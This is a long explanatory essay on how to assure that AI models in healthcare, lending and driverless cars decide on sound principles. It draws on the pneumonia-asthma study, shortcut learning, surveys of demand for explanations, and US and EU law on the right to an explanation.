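# Assurance that AI models decide on sound principles in healthcare, finance and autonomous systems

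## What it means for a model to decide on sound principles

Hospitals, lenders and makers of driverless cars use models to help make decisions about people. A model is a system that turns facts about a case into a prediction, recommendation or action, usually by a rule learned from past data. People who rely on a model or are affected by its outputs want good reason to believe that it decides on sound principles. A principle is sound if it is relevant to the task, lawful, and likely to hold in the conditions where the model will be used. Accurate outputs are not enough to show that a model meets this standard, as a well-known study of pneumonia patients illustrates.

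### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. The project involved several institutions. Its most accurate models were neural networks, whose layers of arithmetic are hard to follow. On one dataset the network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression.

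The reason came from another method in the same comparison, which was less accurate but produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) added in a lecture that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

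A hospital that acted on the rule would have classed asthmatic patients as low-risk and sent them home without the treatment that had kept their death rate down.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the general form of the problem. The risk that a model learns from records is an average over the treatments that doctors were giving at the time. With two options, and with *s* as the share of asthmatic patients who went to intensive care, it comes to this:

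recorded risk = *s* × (risk in intensive care) + (1 − *s*) × (risk at home)

When *s* is close to 1, the risk at home adds almost nothing to the sum. But the decision to admit a patient or send them home depends on the difference between the two risks, and the records of asthmatic patients contained very little information about the risk at home.

Worse, such a mistake can go undetected when acting on a model's predictions makes them come true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a clinic that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so the clinic stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Those patients then die sooner, as the model predicted, and its measured ability to distinguish patients who die sooner from those who live longer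 improves. In the pneumonia case, the deaths of asthmatic patients at home would have contradicted the predictions, so the hospital could have found the error, but only after those patients had died.

The project could have repaired the asthma fault in the neural network, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and repairing it meant changing one number. The project rejected the network because nobody could tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home too.

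Later work supported that worry. Two decades on, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new kind of readable model to 14,199 patients from the original study. The asthma pattern reappeared, along with two that the project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. The abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports a belief that the 1990s network had also learned the chest pain pattern without its builders knowing, which is a likely inference from the data.

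### Three questions about one prediction

The case separates three questions that people tend to run together.

- Is the output right?
- What did the model base it on?
- Is that a good basis?

Whether a basis for a decision is sound depends on the use as well as on the rule. The model correctly predicted that an asthmatic patient in the old records would probably survive, and it based this prediction on the history of asthma. That was a bad basis for deciding whom to admit, but it would have been a good one for a hospital manager forecasting next winter's deaths, assuming that doctors went on treating asthmatic patients as before.

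Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers check outputs by running the model on past cases that weren't used to build it. To find out what the model relied on, they have to read it or probe it. Neither method can show that the basis is good. In the pneumonia study, that required outside knowledge of what asthma does to the lungs and how hospitals respond to it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that a model with an extra input for the care each patient received would probably show asthma raising the risk, but someone has to realise that the input is missing. Caruana and colleagues warn that their own model displays correlations clearly but people still have to work out the causes.

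### Explanation, justification and assurance

An explanation is an account of why a model produced a given output. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) proposes that a useful explanation should let an observer determine how much a particular input influenced the result. An observer might want to know the main factors in a decision, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, or why two similar cases had different outcomes.

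A justification gives reasons why the basis of a decision is a good one. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) uses credit scoring to show how this differs from an explanation. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that being 55 years old contributed 40 percent towards the refusal. If the figure is correct, the explanation is true, but it doesn't establish whether the bank is allowed to count age at all, or whether it should. Górski compares the bank with a judge, who is expected to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, rather than the pattern of neurons that fired during the hearing.

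Writers disagree about whether a justification must include an explanation of how the decision was made. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) allows a justification that does not describe the actual decision process, while *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as part of any justification. The looser usage is risky for models, because a lender could write a persuasive defence of a refusal that has no connection with anything the model computed. Anyone who wants to check a model needs the stricter kind of justification, which defends the basis the model actually used.

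Assurance consists of evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's properties. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, stresses that assurance is no guarantee. It also advises assurers to look for evidence against the system, and to question their own effort if they find none. An explanation may be one piece of evidence, alongside test results, checks on the data and records of how engineers built the system.

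An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read how it decides, such as a short list of rules or a sum in which each input adds or subtracts a visible amount. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model after it has decided. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that in the most common usage such an explanation is itself a second model, built to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour. It can therefore be wrong about the first. Faithfulness is the term for how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the rule it runs. The asthma rule, however, was entirely readable and still a dangerous basis for sending patients home.

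### What makes a principle unsound

A model may base its decision on something irrelevant. Chest X-rays often carry a small marker that shows which side of the patient is the left. Intensive care images can look different from outpatient images, including in these markers, and intensive care has more sick people. A model can therefore score well by using the marker as a stand-in for disease. *RoentMod*, a paper on detecting and correcting such errors, describes this failure as well established. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the answer in the available data but has no dependable link to it elsewhere.

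Other bases for a decision are unlawful even when they help to predict. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the lender Earnest had fed its model the average default rate of each applicant's school. That rate may well help predict repayment, but the office said using it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. Earnest settled and agreed to stop using the rate, though the claims remain allegations.

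A basis can also fail because conditions change. A way of driving that suits an open freeway becomes dangerous once a road crew closes a lane. In June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars whose software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The problem recurred, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Waymo has responded by keeping its cars off freeways for now.

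The asthma rule belongs with the driving example. Asthma is relevant to pneumonia, and doctors may lawfully consider it. The rule would have failed because it depended on the care patients were receiving, and the hospital would have changed that care by following the rule.

### Why builders may not know the rule

Developers of ordinary software break a requirement into smaller ones and trace each to particular lines of code. Developers of a learned model instead choose a general form with adjustable numbers, collect past cases, and pick a measure of error. A computer then compares the model's outputs with what happened in those cases, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this until further changes barely reduce it.

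Builders train a model on examples, such as pictures labelled as cats or obstacles that call for slowing down, instead of writing down what it should look for. As Dstl puts it, training data only "partially expresses requirements". Training keeps any pattern that reduces the model's error, so if past decisions in the data discriminated by sex or ethnicity, the model may reproduce that discrimination as readily as it reproduces medical knowledge.

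Some of these regularities are very hard to anticipate. The readable pneumonia model assigned lower risk to patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure that can indicate kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors seldom ordered the test for patients who looked healthy. If so, the model was indirectly using the doctors' impressions. The researchers discovered another quirk in their dataset only because they could see that the model's curve for heart rate was oddly shaped. The heart rate entry was zero for 91 percent of patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes almost every normal pulse. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered all normal rates as zero.

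A neural network has no such curve to inspect. Logistic regression gives each input a weight, so a doctor can check whether asthma raises or lowers the predicted risk. A neural network combines the inputs in one layer, transforms the results, and combines them again in the next, so the effect of asthma is spread over many numbers and varies with the patient's other characteristics. Even with access to every number in the network, its builders may be unable to state its rule.

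Secrecy also makes models opaque. Rudin calls a function a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if a company keeps it proprietary. A bank that buys credit scores may know less than the vendor about the rule that produces them, and the vendor may not fully understand the rule either.

### Four views and the questions between them

People who accept all of this still disagree about what assurance requires. Some think institutions owe reasons to the people they decide about. Others think proven results are enough, even if nobody can say how the model gets them. Rudin and others want high-stakes models to be readable by design. Dstl's guide reflects a view from safety engineering that developers should document a case for the system, with evidence and arguments that others can challenge. Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact. The first is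 whether testing catches models that are right for the wrong reasons. If it does, the case for relying on results is much stronger. The second and third are whether explanations show how a model really decided and whether they help people judge its advice. If they do neither, a duty to provide them protects nobody, and readable models look more attractive. The fourth is whether legal duties to explain make firms answerable for their decisions or whether firms meet those duties with paperwork.

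## Who asks for assurance, and what they need it for

Evidence about an AI model is useful to the people who ask for it only if it could change what they decide. A bank supervisor and a rejected borrower may both ask a lender to explain its model, the supervisor to decide whether the bank may go on using it and the borrower to decide whether to dispute the refusal. *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), a blog post from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, lists the parties by role: policymakers, regulators, executives, developers, frontline users and the individuals whom the decisions affect.

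### Regulators and buyers

A regulator decides whether to authorise a product, or whether a firm that already uses one must change or stop. That decision covers every case the model will handle, so the regulator needs evidence about many cases: test results from the conditions of use, error rates for different groups of people, and records of where the data came from. An explanation of one output adds little, because a lender could give every applicant an accurate, sensible-looking reason while its model wrongly refused one group far more often than another.

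Good test results may not satisfy a regulator either. Financial supervisors also want to know how a model works, for reasons explained in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Supervisors who cannot understand a model's outputs cannot assess them critically, and may struggle to tell whether the firm is following existing rules. For example, an insurer's model might underprice a risk, and nobody would notice until the losses reached the balance sheet. The paper also relays advice from insurance supervisors to match the depth of an explanation to its audience, with more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders.

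A hospital or bank decides whether to buy a model and is then responsible for how its staff use it. The vendor's accuracy figure from other sites is not enough, because a model can depend on local practice, as the pneumonia models depended on doctors sending asthmatic patients to intensive care. The buyer needs results from its own patients or applicants and a way to keep checking the model after the purchase.

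It also needs to know who is responsible when the model fails. CDEI describes a possible standoff in which developers say the buyer is responsible for using the tool correctly, and executives say the developer is responsible for making it work. The checking may fall to staff. *Who moved my scan?*, an article on early adopters of healthcare AI, notes that healthcare professionals have to do quality assurance on the tools.

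### Clinicians and loan officers

A clinician or loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's advice in a particular case, and overall accuracy is only a starting point for that decision. If a model is right about 95 patients in 100, the clinician knows to expect five errors but doesn't know whether the model is wrong about this patient.

A sign that the case is unusual, or that the model lacks a fact the professional has, would help. A doctor who learned that a low predicted risk rested on a history of asthma could object at once, but would have little use at the bedside for the detailed training-data records a regulator needs. A loan officer may know that an applicant started a better-paid job last week. An explanation is useful if it gives the professional something to check, but not if it would look just as convincing when the model was wrong. Experiments discussed later test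 how often people are convinced by explanations of wrong outputs.

Professionals differ in how much detail they want. The HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* wanted to know why a model had flagged a patient as high-risk so that they could decide whether and how to act, though not all of them needed an explanation.

### Patients, borrowers and people on the road

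A patient deciding whether to consent to care that involves a model needs to know how similar patients fare with and without it, and who will be responsible for the result. A technical description of the model would not help them choose. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of software that reads heart traces, the clinicians interviewed thought that patients want accurate systems that their doctors can trust, and want a clinician rather than a computer to be responsible. One said that explaining more usually just makes patients anxious. Clinicians may be poor judges of what patients want, but patients seem to agree with them about responsibility. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71 percent of patients thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9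 percent disagreed.

To decide whether to contest a refusal, a borrower needs reasons specific enough to reveal a mistake. The model's average accuracy doesn't help with this decision. US law gives refused applicants a right to reasons. The mistake may be in the data, such as a debt the applicant has already repaid, or in the rule itself. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has tested whether different styles of explanation help consumers spot both kinds of error.

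Some faults can be found only by comparing many cases, however well each decision is explained. Massachusetts alleged that the student lender Earnest used a model that penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often. A refused applicant could not have worked out from one letter whether this was true. Lending models therefore still need inspection even if borrowers are given better reasons.

Passengers can decline to get into a driverless car, but pedestrians can't choose whether they encounter one. Neither can inspect the software or use an explanation in the second before a collision, so they depend on someone with access to the evidence and the power to take cars off the road. They could learn a good deal from a record of collisions per mile, compared with human drivers on similar roads. But that record would not have included Waymo's closed-lane incidents this autumn, which caused no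 collisions, so the regulator has to see near misses as well.

### The demand for explanations

In finance, explainability is the top AI topic between firms and their supervisors, according to a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, and the accounting firm EY. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who cite the survey, describe explainability in one footnote as the top issue that firms raise with supervisors, and in another as the top issue that the two sides discuss. If supervisors put the topic on the agenda, the result is weak evidence of what firms want. But the paper also argues that firms will be wary of using models whose workings they don't know, which gives them their own reason to want explainability.

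Surveys of clinicians also point to strong demand for assurance, though some are small. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 79 percent of acute-care clinicians agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust, but only 47 percent agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. Only about 60 people answered, judging by the margins of error. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (2026), a Romanian survey, 87.8 percent of respondents said they would not trust a recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify.

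*The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* surveyed 941 US academic physicians. Of the 144 who had not adopted AI, 58.3 percent gave an insufficient understanding of it as a reason and 56.3 percent gave distrust of its accuracy. The larger figure is hard to interpret, because doctors who don't understand AI may need training rather than a model that explains itself.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a bigger survey that covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February, found different priorities among doctors. Asked what would help them adopt an AI tool, 88 percent rated it important that a trusted body validate its safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it, and 86 percent said the same of data privacy. The other leading requirements were a channel for reporting problems, coverage under ordinary malpractice insurance, and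 a good fit with electronic health records; explanations of the tool's outputs were not among them. The physicians ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory actions and extra requirements to tell patients about the use of AI last.

The best recent source on borrowers is Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), based on a nationally representative sample of 4,073 US adults. Only 20 percent of those to whom the question applied were at least somewhat comfortable with AI approving or denying mortgages. Asked to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan and that AI had made the decision, 63 percent said they would want a list of all the factors and how much each one mattered, 48 percent would want to know what to do differently next time, and 5 percent chose to hear only the decision.

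### When an explanation costs accuracy

People give different answers when getting an explanation means giving up accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. The studies defined an AI as explainable if someone could explain its decisions in non-technical terms. Participants rated explainability as more than moderately important, even for accurate systems, and they cared more about it when the stakes were high or when the AI was rationing something scarce, such as vaccines.

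The researchers then had participants move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants modestly favoured accuracy, and more so when stakes were high, which is also when they had most wanted explanations. In the largest study, with 1,344 people, this effect of stakes was extremely small.

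I would expect people to move that slider somewhat towards accuracy whatever they thought of explanations, because an AI that is never accurate is useless.

 

Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy, which mentioned mistakes, may have pushed people the same way.

Two citizens' juries faced a more realistic choice. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on 36 members of the British public who spent five days in 2019 hearing expert witnesses and debating. The jurors compared three systems:

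- an expert system that explained itself fully but was less accurate than human experts
- a system that matched the experts and gave a partial explanation
- a deep learning system that beat the experts and gave no explanation

Eighty-six percent chose the unexplained system for diagnosing strokes, and 92 percent chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. Only 25 percent chose it for screening job applicants, and 22 percent for a criminal justice decision.

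The jurors' reasons fit the decisions people face in each setting. A stroke patient can do little with an explanation of how the software read a scan, and one juror noted that most such patients never ask for one. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors also thought explanations would help people find and correct bias. The juries did not consider loans, but a refused borrower seems more like the job applicant than the stroke patient.

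Hospital patients, unlike the jurors, have favored explainability over greater accuracy. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Of those who answered the question, 70.2 percent preferred an AI with high accuracy and a comprehensible decision path to one with higher accuracy and an incomprehensible path. The wording probably explains much of the difference from the jurors. The patients' explainable system was still highly accurate, and the question didn't state how much accuracy they would give up, whereas the jurors' fully explained system was worse than a human expert. The patients were also a convenience sample filling in a form, while the jurors had five days of evidence and argument.

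Of the patients surveyed, 72.9 percent wanted doctors and AI to make the diagnosis together, with the doctor making the final decision. For many patients, having a doctor who understands the AI's advice may matter more than understanding it themselves.

### Wanting an explanation and needing one

These surveys are good evidence that people want explanations, but they don't show that people need them. In the Consumer Reports survey, 61 percent wanted the full list of factors when people had made the loan decision without AI, almost the same share as when AI had made it. Much of the demand is for the reasons behind a refusal, whether a person or an AI made the decision. That demand may be reasonable, but polls can't settle the moral question of whether institutions owe people those reasons.

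People may also ask for an explanation when some other protection would serve them better. About half of respondents said that independent audits, a simple way to appeal, or the option to avoid AI decisions would increase their trust in financial companies' use of AI. The question didn't offer explanations as an answer, so the results can't be used to rank them against audits, but they do show that many people would accept checks that someone else carries out. *Who moved my scan?* suggests that clinicians who now prefer accuracy may demand more explanation as liability law develops, because they will have to defend their decisions.

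People who need an explanation may not want it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. Some explanations revealed that the AI was penalising non-White or female borrowers. Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations, which Chan interprets as wilful ignorance. They avoided explanations less when these seemed purely financial. In a further experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate. A bank that gave explanations only to staff who asked for them could therefore leave biased predictions unnoticed.

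A survey can show which assurances people would welcome, but which ones they need depends on the decisions they make. If a loan officer would act differently on learning that a model penalises women, the officer needs to know whether it does, even if they don't ask.

### Stakes, dependence and scale

People accept unexplained models for film recommendations, usually without harm. Medicine, lending and driving are different, partly because the harm can be serious and hard to undo. Nobody can reverse a missed stroke or a fatal crash. A refused loan is less final, since the borrower can apply elsewhere, but they may still lose the house they wanted to buy. In the slider studies, high stakes made people want both explanations and accuracy more, which suggests that high stakes strengthen the case for some kind of assurance without showing which kind.

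The people at risk also depend on others to check the decisions. Patients can't rerun a diagnosis, and borrowers can't see other people's applications, which makes it easier for those responsible to make excuses. Nussberger and colleagues describe a Covid-19 vaccine distribution that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", and the workers had no way of knowing that it was a fairly simple formula people had written by hand.

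A faulty model can harm more people than a careless doctor because it repeats its error wherever the same conditions arise. When lenders share a model, applicants it wrongly refuses may also be unable to get a loan elsewhere. Suppose five lenders each have a one in ten chance of wrongly refusing a sound applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse is one in 100,000. If they all use the same model and the same data, it is one in ten.

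Finance already relies on a few suppliers. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76 percent of the financial firms surveyed used models from OpenAI, and the top three cloud providers served more than 80 percent of firms. A flaw in a widely used model could therefore reach many firms at once, although these firms don't necessarily share a rule for granting credit, since they use such models for many other jobs and often customise them.

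The one advantage of repetition is that a consistent error leaves a pattern an inspector can find, and a single software update can correct the error in every car or branch. Somebody still has to check that the correction worked. Waymo's trouble with closed lanes, for example, came back after its recall.

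## The view that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

On this view, an institution with power over people has to tell them why it treated them as it did. A lender, for example, owes a refused borrower an explanation even if the borrower accepts that the lender's model is accurate. US and European law already impose versions of this duty, mainly on lenders and credit agencies.

### Speaking up for oneself

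*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) makes the moral case in the most detail. In one example, Washington, D.C., set out in 2009 to improve its schools and introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used the model's scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

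Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit is justified only if it protects an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes a burden that nobody could reasonably refuse. The interest she means is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put one's interests to the people in charge and to pursue them under an institution's rules. Before a lender sets its rules, people may want a say in them. Once the rules exist, a borrower who knows them can pay off the right debt before applying. After a refusal, the borrower can look for a mistake and hold the lender to account.

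Her argument covers hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. It can also cover private firms if they control something people need to run their lives, and her example is credit. The argument applies whether a computer or a group of clerks produces the decision. She opens with Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the state arrests and executes without ever telling him the charge.

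The explanation people need depends on how they will use it. To contest a decision, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for thinking it a good one, so they are partly asking for a justification. To plan ahead, they need to know the rule and something about what causes the outcomes it rewards, such as what makes people likely to repay a loan. They don't need a trace of the computation in their own case for either purpose.

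Vredenburgh argues that people need the reasons for decisions about them, against the objection that evidence of wrongdoing would work just as well and be less burdensome. The case of Kyle Behm seems to support the objection. Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a number of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for them but got none. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, used that one piece of information to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh answers that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was using the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one, so she can't see what to object to unless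 she is given the reason behind the rule.

### What an explanation would cost

The harder problem is providing useful explanations at a reasonable cost. A simple explanation may leave out what the person needs to know, a full one may be too difficult for anyone but an expert, and one written for each individual may be too expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free access to experts and advocates who can help them use it. Welfare caseworkers already do something like this. An adviser who sees many people's cases can also notice patterns that none of those people could see alone.

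She supports this with an Australian scheme that sent automatic debt notices to people on benefits. The system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system would assign an income of 1,000 dollars to every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing, and would calculate that the person had been overpaid. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see why their notices were wrong, even though nobody had explained their individual cases.

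The example gives Vredenburgh only limited support, because its rule was a line of arithmetic that people had written, so a short description of it could also be complete. A model learned from data may have no description that is both short and accurate. Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and testing whether its outputs match those of the opaque one. She accepts that some descriptions will be "very abstract and somewhat inaccurate". When the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, she would prohibit an opaque procedure that gave people no chance to learn how to comply with its rules. She would tolerate vaguer explanations for benefits that people compete for, such as jobs, as long as every candidate is equally well informed.

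### The case against a general right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases, and for most meanings of "explanation", people have no right to an explanation of automated decisions. In their view, an explanation of a single decision or of a whole automated system is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or a worse way to secure what matters than some alternative. For example, an audit can reveal discrimination by a lender that a letter to one applicant usually can't. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. They concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right.

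The complaint about singling out automation doesn't apply to Vredenburgh's view, because the right Vredenburgh defends also covers human bureaucracies. The point about rarity is more serious. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) supplies much of an answer, though it doesn't reply to Karlan and Kugelberg by name. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases lets people object to the system as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the system is acceptable in general and wrong about them. An applicant who agrees with the lender on all the facts but wants to dispute its conclusion needs to know the reasoning behind it.

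People may be owed reasons for decisions about them even if few of those decisions are wrong. Courts allow appeals although most convictions are presumably sound, because a defendant has no other way to show that theirs is unsound. A refused borrower is in a similar position. The rarity of errors does matter if explanations are expensive, since everyone then pays to catch a few mistakes.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that requiring explanations can make decisions worse. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and the person can have it independently checked. They find that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the right criteria have to be discovered along the way. Choosing a chief executive might be such a decision, since a committee that had to fix checkable criteria in advance could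 miss the best candidate. They conclude that self-advocacy can't justify a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require a full one in particular cases.

I find the objections convincing against a right to reasons for every important decision, though much less convincing against such a right for borrowers. Loan applicants can check many of the facts behind a refusal, such as a debt or a salary, and correcting one of them can change the result. But a second specialist is more likely than a stroke patient to catch a misread scan. Defenders of explanation in medicine usually argue for it on grounds other than catching errors. Buijsman reports the argument that doctors can't respect a patient's dignity and autonomy unless they can explain the diagnosis or the treatment they recommend.

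Buijsman also offers a way to meet the demand without explaining the model. People need an explanation of the decision, and a human who decides for their own reasons can give one, even if an opaque system assisted. This works only if the human really decides, because a loan officer who approves whatever the model approves has no separate reasons to offer.

### What US lenders have to tell applicants

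US lenders had to give reasons long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that puts it into effect, a lender that refuses an application must normally send the applicant a notice within 30 days. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. A lender can't satisfy the rule by citing its internal policies or saying the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and a list of more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

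This falls well short of what Vredenburgh wants. In the letter, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short or explaining why residence matters. Under the commentary, a lender that counted the age of the applicant's car has to say so, even if the applicant can't see the connection with repaying a loan. The borrower gets an explanation but no justification, which is enough to dispute a wrong fact but offers little help to someone who thinks the rule itself is unreasonable.

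In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a circular telling lenders that they had to give specific and accurate reasons even when a model's complexity or opacity made that difficult. In effect, this told lenders not to use a model they couldn't explain to applicants. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal removed an official interpretation of the law but didn't change the statute or the rule, neither of which makes an exception for complex models.

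In 2024 Colorado passed an AI law to extend the idea beyond credit. It covered decisions about loans, jobs, housing, insurance and health care. A company that used AI in deciding against someone would have had to give the principal reasons, explain how the AI contributed, and let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators amended the law before those duties began, and the amended version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state has recently adopted rules to go with it.

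The closest US rule on software that advises doctors is written for clinicians, and how it applies depends on whether they can review the basis of the advice themselves.

### What European law gives people

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

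For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) said that it contained no legally binding one. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since changed the legal position.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. If that were right, a borrower could be left without an explanation from either, because the bank doesn't know how the score is calculated and SCHUFA, which does, would not be the one deciding. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern about a gap in legal protection and its finding that a low score led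 the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract worth only 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from saying more than it already had, and lost in 2019. It then provided nothing further. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, the City of Vienna declared that the company had done enough.

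The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had given her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court that heard her next challenge saw clear signs that this account was false, since the actual assessment had led to the refusal. A court-appointed expert said CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could verify this information.

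The CJEU, by contrast, held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Dun & Bradstreet must tell her which of her data it used in a way she can understand, however complex the calculation. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The company must also explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it reported to her.

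The court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access when it would expose a trade secret. A company that invokes a secret must show the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The expert's list would have let CK check the explanation, but it included more than most people could follow. The explanation the court requires is easier to read but harder to verify, so officials do much of the checking when a company pleads secrecy.

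Later rulings have set limits. In June 2026 Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man who had asked a credit agency to explain its scoring. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019, and a bad score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice. A lower court thought this possibility was enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that the company actually made such a decision about him. Customers may find this hard to prove, since a shop can leave an option off the payment page.

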